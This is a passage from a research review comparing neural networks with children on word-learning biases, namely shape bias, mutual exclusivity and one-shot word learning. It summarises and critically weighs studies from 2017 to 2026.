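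### Shape over colour, then texture over shape

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, gave the matching test to Inception, a network trained on over a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. With Linda Smith's photographs of objects from her laboratory's experiments with children, the network chose the shape match over the colour match 68% of the time. With photographs the researchers found online, it did so 97% of the time.

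The 97% may overstate how much the network relies on shape. In one of the online sets, the network had to match a silver tuning fork with either a black tuning fork or a silver guitar capo. A network that matched objects by kind would also pick the black tuning fork, so the test can't separate shape from kind, as with Markman and Hutchinson's cow and pig.

Ritter and colleagues also trained the network 15 times from different random starting weights. The finished networks were almost equally accurate, but their shape scores on Smith's photographs varied, with an average of 63% and a standard deviation of about 5 points. The researchers concluded that accuracy alone doesn't reveal a network's biases. That is a fair warning, but the test had only 50 sets of pictures, so 5 points is two or three sets.

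ImageNet has far more labelled examples than any toddler encounters. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) asked whether a network could acquire a shape bias from the kind of training that Smith and colleagues gave 17-month-olds. Their simplest network received each object as 60 ones and zeros, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture. They trained it to name objects by shape, then tested it on objects with new shapes, colours and textures.

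Before training, the network chose the shape match 35% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three objects. After training on four names with three objects each, it chose shape 80% of the time. The toddlers had reached 70% after four names with two objects each. A convolutional network, which processes a picture through small overlapping patches, needed somewhat more examples when given images, reaching 75% after eight names with six examples each. These networks went through their few examples hundreds of times, but the toddlers also heard each object named at least 70 times over seven weeks.

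Different training can produce a different bias. When Feinman and Lake named objects by colour, the convolutional network acquired a colour bias from only two names with three examples each. Colour is easier to learn than shape because a single pixel can reveal it. So a network can quickly learn an overhypothesis about names, but the names in its training determine whether that overhypothesis concerns shape.

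Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. People chose the shape category on 96% of the trials where they named either the shape or the texture. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet did so between 17% and 43% of the time. This differs from what Ritter and colleagues found but doesn't contradict it, because they had compared shape only with colour.

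Networks may not need to learn much about overall shape to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of a cat. The correct label was still among its five best guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. They also made a version of ImageNet in which every picture had the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Training on these pictures raised the shape score of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, from 22% to 81%.

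Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, achieved a similar change without paintings. They suspected that a standard training step contributed to the bias. In this step, the computer cuts out a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges it, which is more likely to keep a patch of fur intact than the outline of a dog. Using larger crops, adding random colour changes, blur and noise, and training for longer raised ResNet-50's shape score from 19.5% to 62.2%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

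The network scored 19.5% because it named the shape category on 12% of the pictures and the texture category on 48%. The score excludes the other 40%, on which the network gave neither answer. Hermann and colleagues also found that they could extract more information about shape from the network's later layers than its answers reflected.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, pointed out that the texture in Geirhos and colleagues' pictures covered the background as well as the object, whereas children in the standard experiment see texture only on the object. Tartaglini and colleagues used the same pictures in a matching test and gradually replaced the background with white. ResNet-50 chose shape 2% of the time with the full background and slightly more than half the time without it. For several other networks,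 the rate rose to between 70% and 80%.

They also made 256 new objects by combining 16 simple shapes with 16 textures, which is even closer to the test with children. The networks relied less on shape here, and some preferred texture when the objects were large. But three trained networks chose shape more often than untrained networks of the same design. This is better evidence for a learned shape bias than the results with familiar outlines, because these objects were not in the networks' training.

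### What happens when a cue is missing

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, rejected the cue-conflict test altogether. They objected to the textured backgrounds and also to the "textures" themselves, which often contained recognisable pieces of shape, such as parts of chairs. They also noted that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons, which showed the outlines of the categories and may have encouraged them to go by shape.

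In their cue-removal test, 20 people and 12 networks classified pictures from 16 familiar categories. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupted the shapes of parts as well. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and some of the networks kept.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
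|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training reduces this dependence. The results for CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, were closest to people's.

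The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it looks in the table. By the researchers' own measurements, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape information, while their texture filter left about half of the texture. Some of the gap between 28% and 80% must come from this difference. The results do show that these networks need local shape to recognise ordinary objects, but not that they would favour shape over texture if the two conflicted, so the title claims more than the experiment supports.

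### New names for new objects

Vision-language models accept both pictures and text, so researchers can teach them a new name by putting labelled examples in the input. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude with photographs of toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours. In one task, a model saw a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube.

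The models tended to rely on shape, though how strongly varied with the model and the task. In both naming tasks, they relied on shape more when they saw photographs of the blocks than when they read descriptions of them. They also relied on it more when the description mentioned shape first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when it mentioned colour first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the feature mentioned first as more important. This resembles the reasoning in Frank and Goodman's model, where a listener assumes that the speaker chose words for a reason.

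Most of the evidence for extending a single name came from trials with three examples. When the researchers gave Gemini only one example, it still tended to extend the name by shape, but the results were noisy and inconsistent.

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with people on much stranger objects. The researchers used an image generator to create images of 30 familiar things, 30 hybrids (such as a cross between a boar and a toaster) and 30 objects unlike anything real, and gave each an invented name. They then altered each object in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts, deforming its shape or changing its colour. Thirty people and the models saw an original beside an altered version and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name.

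For both people and models, adding or removing parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings far more than changing the colour or background. Across all conditions, the correlation between people's ratings and a model's ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

But the models kept applying the name much more readily than people did. By the tenth stage of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the last stage, people also rated unfamiliar objects about two points lower than familiar ones, whereas the models' ratings were similar for both.

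One model, Qwen2-VL, accepted some names that had nothing to do with the object's shape. When Tür and colleagues showed it 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, it gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases. None of the 30 people failed similar checks. Some of the model's apparent willingness to extend names may therefore be a general tendency to agree. The researchers ran this check only on Qwen2-VL, and all five models they studied were fairly small or old by 2026, so stronger models may be more selective.

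The study is also weaker evidence for a shape bias than the matching test, because it never tests shape directly against another feature. The instructions for altering shape specified a "bold and unmistakable" distortion, while the new texture faded in gradually, and there is no common scale for comparing a stage of melting a chair with a stage of recolouring it. The difference between people and models is easier to trust, since both rated the same pictures.

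### Data, objective or communication

Training data is the best-supported influence on the bias, because researchers have changed the bias by training networks on paintings, larger crops or names based on colour. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on images from different fields. It tended to depend more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images, so the same design can evidently learn whichever preference suits its task.

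A network's *objective*, the task it is trained to do, seems to matter less. Hermann and colleagues compared networks trained to name pictures with networks trained without labels, for example to detect how far a picture had been rotated. Some objectives raised the shape score and others lowered it, but every network relied more on texture than on shape.

A network can prefer shape without learning names, though. Tartaglini and colleagues tested a network that had learned without labels from head-camera video of a single child's life between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It chose shape between 70% and 80% of the time when familiar outlines appeared on a white background. Smith and colleagues' toddlers, by contrast, learned to use shape only when they heard names. The network may have learned to treat pictures with the same shape as similar, which is different from expecting things with the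 same shape to share a name.

CLIP's similarity to people suggests that language might help in other ways, but CLIP differs from the older networks in its design and training pictures as well as in having captions. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* by adding language to ordinary training on labelled pictures. In one of their methods, if a language model represents written descriptions of two categories as similar, training pushes the network to represent pictures from those categories as similar too. Another passes the picture's features through part of a language model before the network gives its answer.

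Both methods shifted the network's answers from texture towards shape in a cue-conflict test with pictures such as a car with the texture of a keyboard. It is less clear that the meaning of the descriptions caused the shift. In a different test, where hair colour was a misleading clue to whether a face was a man's or a woman's, the descriptions raised accuracy from 61% to 72%, but descriptions assigned to the wrong categories still raised it to 69%. Gowda and colleagues did not report a test of wrongly assigned descriptions for shape, so some of the shift towards shape may also come from the extra training constraint.

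These explanations leave open why people name so many objects by shape. Portelance and colleagues (2021), whom Tür and colleagues cite, propose that the shape bias results from efficient communication. Allen and colleagues' blocks show how this could work. They come in ten shapes and four colours, which makes 40 kinds of block. A word for a shape narrows these to four, while a word for a colour leaves ten. Speakers who wanted to be understood with one word would therefore do better to name the shape. If there were four shapes and ten colours, they would do better to name the colour, so this account still depends on what people need to tell apart.

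### Does a matching score show a matching mechanism?

A network can score like a child for quite different reasons. In Tartaglini and colleagues' first experiment, untrained copies of ResNet-50 showed a fairly strong shape bias. They had learned nothing about names or objects, so the score must have come from the network's design and the pictures. For the new objects, placing the shapes in different positions brought the untrained copies down to chance. Feinman and Lake had earlier supplied texture separately from the visible image, because otherwise even an untrained network favoured shape.

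Ritter and colleagues proposed that a network like theirs could explain how people learn words from one example, partly because its shape bias grew early in training, as children's was thought to grow with age. That parallel now looks weaker, since Abdelrahim and Frank's meta-analysis found no reliable change with age. Ritter and colleagues also cautioned that behaviour often doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, and suggested disabling individual units to see which ones produce the bias.

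In a matching test based on embeddings, the network never receives the word "dax". The researcher's rule assigns the name to the most similar picture, so the result would be the same if nobody had named anything. Children, however, answer differently when asked about names than when asked about similarity.

Allen and colleagues also asked vision-language models to pick the odd one out from a group of blocks, without giving any block a name. The models still tended to group the blocks by shape, so at least part of their preference for shape is not specific to names. For Claude and GPT, the effect of using pictures instead of text appeared to reverse in this task, though the reversal was statistically reliable only for Claude.

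## Do neural networks give a new label to the unnamed object?

A child who sees a ball and a whisk, and knows only the word "ball", tends to pick the whisk when asked for the "dax". Gandhi and Lake (2019) gave networks an abstract version of this task in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*. They paired 100 words with 100 objects, one to one, and represented each word and object only by its own unit. A network learned 90 of the pairs and then received one of the ten remaining words. A learner that had noticed the one-to-one pattern would put all its probability on the ten objects that still had no name.

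An untrained network puts about 10% of the probability on unnamed objects, since they are ten of its 100 possible answers. Training usually lowered that share. Gandhi and Lake tried more than 400 networks, and almost all came to put most or all of the probability on objects that already had names. The exceptions were networks with a penalty for overconfidence, which stayed at the untrained level. In informal tests, even thousands of one-to-one pairs didn't help. Networks that translate one sequence into another developed the same preference, which is the opposite of children's.

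### Why unused answers become improbable

The standard training method explains much of this. For each word, the network computes a score z for every object and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k)

The usual loss, called *cross-entropy*, is −log p for the correct object, where p is the probability the network gives an object. The loss's slope with respect to an object's score is p − 1 for the correct object and p for every other object. Training moves each score against its slope, so the correct object's score rises and all the others fall. A familiar object's score stays up because the object is correct on one example in 90, but an unnamed object is never correct, so every example pushes its score down.

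Part of each score comes from weights that the network uses for all words, so the unnamed objects also score low for "dax". Nothing raises their scores, because the network has never had an example in which "dax" meant something other than the ball. Suppose the ten unnamed objects each score 2 points below the other 90. Their combined probability is then 10e^−2 / (90 + 10e^−2), or about 1.5%. With only one familiar and one unnamed object to choose from, the unnamed one would have a 12% probability.

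This does no harm if the unused answers will never be correct, but it matters when new categories keep arriving, as they do for a child. Gandhi and Lake trained an image classifier on ImageNet photographs, with some categories much more common than others. After about 9,000 photographs, the classifier gave a total probability of less than 5% to the categories it had not yet seen. But more than 5% of the incoming photographs were from new categories until the classifier had seen about 111,000.

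In a similar experiment with handwritten characters, the researchers gave the network a signal whenever a character came from a new category and raised the scores of all unseen categories. Its predictions for these characters improved, so the network could benefit from exclusion, but only because the researchers had identified which characters were new.

### Making words compete

In *Deep daxes*, Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020) got networks to choose the unnamed object for a new label by changing either how the networks were trained or how they chose. The networks learned how strongly to associate words with objects, from transcripts of speech to children in one experiment and from captioned photographs in another. Training strengthened the link between a word and an object that occurred together. Depending on the version, it also weakened the word's links to wrong objects ("ball"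 doesn't mean the cup), the object's links to wrong words (the ball isn't called "cup"), or both.

The simplest way to decide which object a new word refers to is to pick the one most strongly associated with it. The alternative is to pick the object that a speaker would be most likely to call by that word. Suppose "dax" has an association of 1 with both the ball and the whisk, while "ball" has an association of 9 with the ball and 1 with the whisk. The first method produces a tie. But a speaker who chose words in proportion to these numbers would call the ball "dax" only 10% of the time and the whisk "dax" 50% of the time, so the second method picks the whisk. This calculation formalizes Eve Clark's explanation of the effect in children, although Le (2026) notes that researchers still debate what kind of inference children make.

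The table shows how often the networks chose the new object for a new word.

| Training weakened links with | Speech data, strongest association | Speech data, reasoning about the speaker | Photographs, strongest association | Photographs, reasoning about the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objects | 37% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| Wrong words | 67% | 78% | 54% | 54% |
| Both | 87% | 90% | 80% | 79% |
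| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 45% | 45% |

The networks performed close to chance when only objects competed. To do better, they needed words to compete for the same object, either during training or when choosing. With photographs, competition between objects also helped, probably because it taught the networks to tell similar-looking things apart.

The researchers gave these networks some help that a child doesn't get by letting the new words and objects appear in training as wrong answers. "Dax" could therefore turn up as a wrong name for the ball, which directly weakens the link between the two that the network has to reject in the test. *Mutual Exclusivity in Pragmatic Agents* (Ohmer, Franke and König, 2021) describes a deep network that shows the effect without this help.

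*Reinforcement of Semantic Representations in Pragmatic Agents* (2020), an earlier study by the same three researchers, separated reasoning while learning from reasoning while choosing. They trained simple listeners that each stored a table of associations between up to ten words and ten objects. Literal listeners looked up only the word they heard, while pragmatic listeners also considered which other words the speaker could have used. On an index where 0 means choosing unnamed objects at chance and 1 means always choosing them, the literal listeners scored 0 and the pragmatic ones 1.

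The researchers then swapped the tables. Pragmatic listeners using a table that a literal listener had learned still scored at least 0.99, so reasoning at the moment of choice was enough. Literal listeners using a pragmatic listener's table scored between 0.42 and 0.54. They didn't reason about the speaker, but the table already favoured unnamed objects for new words because a pragmatic listener's answer depends on the whole table. When the listener correctly matched one word with one object, training also strengthened the links between the other words and the other objects.

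Reasoning at the moment of choice can't always make up for earlier learning. In another version, the speaker and the listener had to invent a language together. Literal pairs learned never to choose the objects withheld from training, much as Gandhi and Lake's networks did, and adding the reasoning after training didn't help.

Pragmatic listeners also learned words faster, especially when some words were much rarer than others, as in real languages. However, the researchers had programmed pragmatic reasoning into these listeners, so the experiments don't show how a learner would come to reason this way.

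### Hearing words and seeing objects

Some networks show the effect without any reasoning about speakers. In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024) trained a network on recordings of spoken words paired with photographs. It learned words for 13 kinds of thing, such as clocks and elephants, and never received the 20 test words, even as wrong answers. When it heard a new word such as "guitar" and had to choose between a guitar and an elephant, it picked the unnamed object 56% to 60% of the time, depending on how much the researchers had trained its vision and hearing beforehand. A different loss function raised this to 64%.

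New objects might have appeared in the background of the training photographs, so the researchers checked whether the network had learned some of the new words. When both objects were new, it performed at about chance. When it was given a new word that didn't match the new object, such as "ball" with a guitar, it still chose the new object 53% to 59% of the time. When it was given a familiar word, it usually chose the familiar object, so it wasn't simply choosing whichever object was new.

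The effect seems to come from how training arranges words and pictures in the network's embeddings. Training pulls each familiar word towards pictures of what it names and pushes it away from other pictures, so the familiar categories spread apart. New words and new pictures both tend to fall between these categories, so they are more similar to each other than to most familiar things. This doesn't require a rule that each object has only one name.

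The arrangement also explains some failures. "Bus" begins like "boat", which the network knew, and when it had to choose between a bus and a boat, it picked the boat 91% of the time. Even the network's average result is modest compared with that of two- and three-year-olds, who chose the unnamed object 84% of the time in Lewis and colleagues' study. The effect also peaked early in training and then weakened, whereas in children it grows as they learn more words.

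*The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (Oneață, Nortje and colleagues, 2025) used a better network to compare training on one language with training on two. Networks trained on English, French or Dutch alone chose the new object 66% to 68% of the time. Adding a second language lowered the score by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, adding Dutch raised the score on French words by 1.8 points. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that a second language reduces the bias toward the new object.

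The findings on children are similarly mixed. Lewis and colleagues' meta-analysis found tentative signs of a weaker effect in bilingual children, but Bleijlevens and colleagues found no reliable difference. The networks recognised the familiar words almost perfectly in every language, so a smaller vocabulary can't explain their lower scores, though it might in the studies of children. Oneață and colleagues suspect that learning a second language moves the networks' representations of familiar pictures closer together, making new things easier to confuse with them. Children might accept a second name for a different reason, such as knowing that the speaker uses another language.

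### Does the effect need referents?

*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for the effect in models that learn only from text. The study trained 45 small language models on about four million words of speech to children. A typical test asked for the next word after "there is a cup and a book. that is a cup. this is a". If the model assigned only one name to each thing, mentioning the cup again should have made "cup" less likely as the next word. Instead, it made "cup" more likely in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the models' size and length of training. This repetition effect was about half as strong in the largest models with the most training as in the smallest with the least, but the direction never reversed.

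Predicting that a noun will be repeated should work well for a model of parents' speech. The nouns in the test had a 36% chance, on average, of coming up again within three sentences. Only 524 of about 894,000 sentences contained two of these nouns.

Cacioli also tested invented words. After a sentence introducing a familiar object and an unfamiliar one, the models favoured an invented word over the familiar noun on an average of 2.7 of 8 items. This rose to 6 of 8 when Cacioli removed the familiar object, leaving nothing to exclude. The invented words apparently made one another more likely. Without this check, a researcher could have mistaken that effect for exclusion.

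Cacioli suggests that the effect may require referents, since the earlier models that showed it all had objects to attach words to. This is plausible but far from established. As Cacioli acknowledges, it rests on comparing separate studies, whose models also differed in design and training. The main test used only familiar nouns, so it did not measure whether the models could find the meaning of a new word.

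Gandhi and Lake's networks had objects to choose from and still preferred the familiar ones, so having objects is clearly not enough by itself to make a network choose the unnamed one. The objects don't need to be visible either, since those in Ohmer and colleagues' 2020 study were only entries in a table. Competition between words explains the difference between these two results better than the presence of objects does. Cacioli's findings are good evidence that small models learn from parents' speech to predict repetition, but the largest model had only 33.5 million parameters, so they aren't evidence of what much larger text models do.

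### Vision-language models

Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, tested models that accept both pictures and text. They generated pictures of living rooms and bedrooms containing everyday objects and strange computer-made shapes. They then asked questions such as "Where is the dax?", and the model had to mark the object's location. The score counts only cases in which the model had correctly found the familiar objects:

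score = (new object chosen − familiar object chosen) / (new object chosen + familiar object chosen)

Here "chosen" means the share of cases in which the model marked that kind of object. A score of 1 means the model never gave the new word to a familiar object, and −1 means that whenever it chose a familiar or an unnamed object, it chose a familiar one. The last row of the table gives the score for random choices among the objects.

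| Model | One familiar and one new object | Two familiar and one new object |
|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| F-LMM | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| LISA | 0.03 | −0.42 |
| Sa2VA | −0.04 | −0.48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.06 | −0.42 |
| OMG-LLaVA | −0.11 | −0.68 |
| Random choice | 0 | −0.33 |

Only CogVLM and F-LMM were clearly above chance with one familiar object. Scores fell by 0.46 on average when a second was added. Thai and colleagues emphasise this fall, but random choices would account for 0.33 of it, because there are then two familiar objects to choose from and still only one new one. CogVLM in particular remained well above chance. Gemini's score is hard to interpret because the model marked nothing for about 90% of the new words.

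All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Tür and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a task that resembles Markman and Wachtel's test with a single object. Among other captioned pictures, they showed each model one with an invented name, such as a chair called "blomwich", and then asked it to name an altered version of that picture. All five models used the invented name least often for familiar objects and most often for completely new ones. This fits a reluctance to accept second names, but a model might also write "chair" because it has seen that word with chairs so many times. The study also didn't make the models choose between a familiar object and a new one, and it didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

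### Using the rule and learning from it

A model that can reason in words could solve the child's problem by elimination, even if its training had given it no general preference for one name per object. In *MEBench*, every model did better when the prompt listed the objects, as in "a dog, a cat, and a dax". But such a list already implies that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, so the model doesn't have to assume this.

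Researchers need more than a model's immediate choice to tell whether exclusion shapes its learning. They could train it on scenes where a new word might refer to several things and test whether it learns the right meaning sooner than a similar model that doesn't use exclusion. The faster learning and swapped tables in Ohmer and colleagues' study are evidence of this kind, though only for very small vocabularies. The tests of vision-language models don't provide such evidence. Answering a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so without the earlier conversation it has no record of what "dax" meant.

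## Can training make a network learn words from one example?

A trained network can learn a new word in two ways. In-context learning relies on examples in the model's input, so the word is lost when the conversation ends. In weight learning, further training adjusts the weights until the model handles the examples correctly, and the change lasts. When a network is trained on only one example of a word, it often learns too little or applies the word where it doesn't belong.

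### Why one example is a poor lesson

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts. Some of the facts gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description. The test gave the model a description and four names to choose from. With all the facts in its input, the model chose the right name nearly every time. After fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) on the same facts, it was almost never right, although random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

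The fine-tuned model scored so far below chance because, like Gandhi and Lake's networks, it tended to choose answers that had been correct in training. The training texts sometimes put other celebrities' names last, and the model always chose one of those names. The gap between the methods was smaller for nonsense facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", though fine-tuning still did worse.

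The test closest to learning a word from one example was hard for both methods. The model was told only which larger category an invented category belonged to, and had to infer what followed from that. Putting the facts in the input helped only slightly.

Training on one text can also disturb what a model already knows. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on single odd texts, one of which associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on that text, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Such spillover was worst when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training. This pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text. It is a problem for teaching new words, because a model would usually give them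 a low probability. The pattern was much weaker when the researchers put the texts in the model's input instead of training on them.

Both problems can be reduced. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the facts in its input, had it write rephrasings and inferences from them, and added these to the training texts. Fine-tuning then often did better than in-context learning. Sun and colleagues found that discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut the spillover in one model by a median of 96%, while the model still remembered the text.

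Another option is to train only the new word's embedding. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) did this with invented words for properties of a model's answers. For one property, the model succeeded 66% of the time after this training, compared with 28% when it had five examples in its prompt. The training used more than those five examples, so the result is evidence for learning through weights in general, not for learning from one example.

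### Practising on thousands of words

Meta-learning changes the weights for a different purpose. It trains a model on many small learning tasks, called episodes, so that the model becomes better at learning new ones. For words, an episode might go like this:

1. Choose a word and hide it wherever it occurs.
2. Give the model a few sentences that use the hidden word.
3. Test the model on another sentence with the same word.
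4. Adjust the weights to make the right answer more probable, then start again with a different word.

In an episode from *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025), the hidden words are Tokyo, London, Paris and Beijing. One of the example sentences for Tokyo mentions a sushi festival, and the model must pick the city that completes a sentence about going to see the cherry blossoms. Because the hidden words keep changing, the training rewards the model for using the example sentences well.

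Wang, Jiang and colleagues call their version Minnow in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025). Each episode has five sentences, such as "Susie learned to ski last winter", with the same placeholder replacing the new word in each. The model predicts the whole sequence word by word, so each sentence after the first tests what it has learned from the earlier ones. The researchers also mixed in ordinary sentences so that the model could learn the rest of the language.

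Wang and colleagues took their general approach from earlier work, including Lake and Baroni (2023). In each episode of that study, a network received pairs of inputs and correct outputs and had to infer what the symbols meant in that episode. Minnow needs only sentences, so ordinary text can supply thousands of episodes.

Wang and colleagues trained one set of small networks on 5.8 million words of speech to children, with 7,790 practice words, and another set on 7.8 million words of more varied text, with 15,821 practice words. A child hears roughly 3 to 12 million words a year. They compared these networks with Llama-3 8B, a language model trained on far more text.

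In the main test, the model received four sentences for each of four words that had not appeared in its training. It then had to choose which of those words belonged in another sentence. For Llama, "dax" replaced the new word.

| Model | Speech to children | More varied text |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained with Minnow | 72% | 77% |
| Llama-3 8B | 71% | 78% |
| Llama-3 8B, with the new word deleted | 58% | 70% |
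| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned with Minnow | 79% | 87% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The small networks did impressively well to match Llama, but the third row suggests that a model can beat guessing on this test without learning the verb. Sentences about skiing tend to mention snow and mountains, so a model can match them even when the verb is missing. This shortcut accounts for most of Llama's advantage over guessing. The researchers ran this check only on Llama, so we can't tell how much the small networks relied on the same shortcut.

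Another of their tests removes the shortcut and uses only one example of each word. The model might receive "A dax needs two people" for one word and "She dax at the group" for another, and then decide which word fits "The colonel dax us to a hotel." Llama was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and fine-tuning with Minnow raised this to 83%. The small networks trained on varied text averaged 77%. Those trained on speech to children averaged about 67% and did worse than chance at telling verbs from adverbs.

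The models often learn only part of a word's meaning from one sentence, like the children who worked out that "chromium" was a colour word. In one example, a collector inspects an antique watch and calls it a "swiz", which disappoints the seller. The fine-tuned Llama defined the word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic", which leaves out that a swiz is a deliberate trick.

Fine-tuning changed only how Llama represents two special symbols, the placeholder and the mark between sentences, so Llama must already have had most of the ability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from no longer using "dax", which the model might associate with something irrelevant.

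Minnow also doesn't help the model retain words. It reuses the same placeholder for a different word in the next episode, so the model loses each word once its examples leave the input. For the model to retain a word, someone would still have to train the weights on it.

### Learning names for things in view

Minnow's words have no objects attached to them, but earlier researchers had tried to teach networks the names of visible objects. Hill and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to learn the names of objects in a simulated room. Frozen (2021) connected pictures to a language model whose weights stayed fixed and, according to Tür and colleagues, could learn new visual concepts from examples in its input. MEWL (2023), a benchmark built from familiar shapes and colours, tested models when it was unclear what a new word referred to, and they did far worse than people.

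Newer models can pick up an invented name from a single picture. In Tür and colleagues' naming task, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the invented name most often of the five models tested. Models that adopted a name tended to keep using it as the object changed, though less often. So even models well behind the best of late 2026 could, to some extent, apply a name to changed versions of an object after one example.

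### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

All these models had either practised learning words or trained on far more data than a child receives. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a fairly generic network could learn without either. The network trained on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1% of the child's waking life and includes 37,500 transcribed utterances.

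The network learned to give similar embeddings to words and video frames that occurred together, and different embeddings to those that didn't. Nobody built in a preference for whole objects, shapes or one name per thing. When asked to match a word to one of four frames from the child's video, the network was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories. A network trained with the utterances shuffled among the frames scored 26.7%, close to the 25% expected by chance. On unfamiliar photographs of single objects from 64 categories, the original network scored 34.7%.

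This is good evidence that a learner can start connecting words with things without constraints designed for word learning, but not that it can do so from one example. Vong and colleagues estimate that the network could learn many words from ten to a hundred natural pairings of word and referent. But it went through the recordings up to 400 times, so ten pairings could amount to 4,000 presentations.

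Some constraints on word learning might also have helped. The child's family mostly said "hand" while the child played with sand, and the network wrongly linked "hand" to sand. A learner that already knew the word "sand" and avoided giving things a second name would have had reason to look for another meaning for "hand".

Several groups have since tested how robust the result is. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, trained separate networks on recordings from each of three children. The best network for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43% on 41 categories. The child whose network scored lowest often heard parents discussing things that were not in view.

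Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, removed the hundreds of repetitions. A network that went through the original child's recordings once, in order, scored 27.5%, barely above chance. Letting it revisit stored scenes and learn from the video itself raised this to 43.4%, compared with 57.3% for repeated training on shuffled data. Children presumably also remember earlier scenes, but this network could store more than half of the video. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, added a preference for treating the scene as separate objects, which improved accuracy by 2.6 points.

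The largest follow-up, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best network scored 81.6% on photographs of 60 kinds of object, but it relied on a separate vision network trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. Networks that learned vision only from the children's videos did far worse. Clear examples also helped: according to an automatic check, only about 10% of utterances referred to something visible, yet training on those alone gave 88.8%, better than training on everything.

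### The child's biases, or only the same scores?

If children learn how words work as they go along, each new word should need fewer examples. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) measured this using parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to some power. With a power of 1, doubling the age would double the odds. The fitted powers were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550.

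For small language models trained on speech to children, the equivalent power was close to 1. The models kept learning but did not get better at learning. Meta-learning could supply some of what they lack. Frank names learning to learn as one likely cause of children's acceleration, along with better memory and faster processing. Part of the acceleration could also come from children talking more, because parents report what children say. Frank tested only ordinary language models, so we don't know whether training with Minnow would produce a learning curve like a child's.

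Even if it did, the biases behind the curve could be different. Minnow's episodes contain only sentences, with nothing to look at and no speaker to watch. A network can learn from them that a word after "a" is probably a noun, but it can't learn that solid objects are named by shape. In meta-learning, a network learns the regularities its practice tasks share, just as a Bayesian learner can learn its priors from earlier words. Feinman and Lake's networks became biased towards colour when the names they learned were based on colour. To produce a child's biases in this way, researchers would need practice tasks that resemble a child's experience in the relevant respects.

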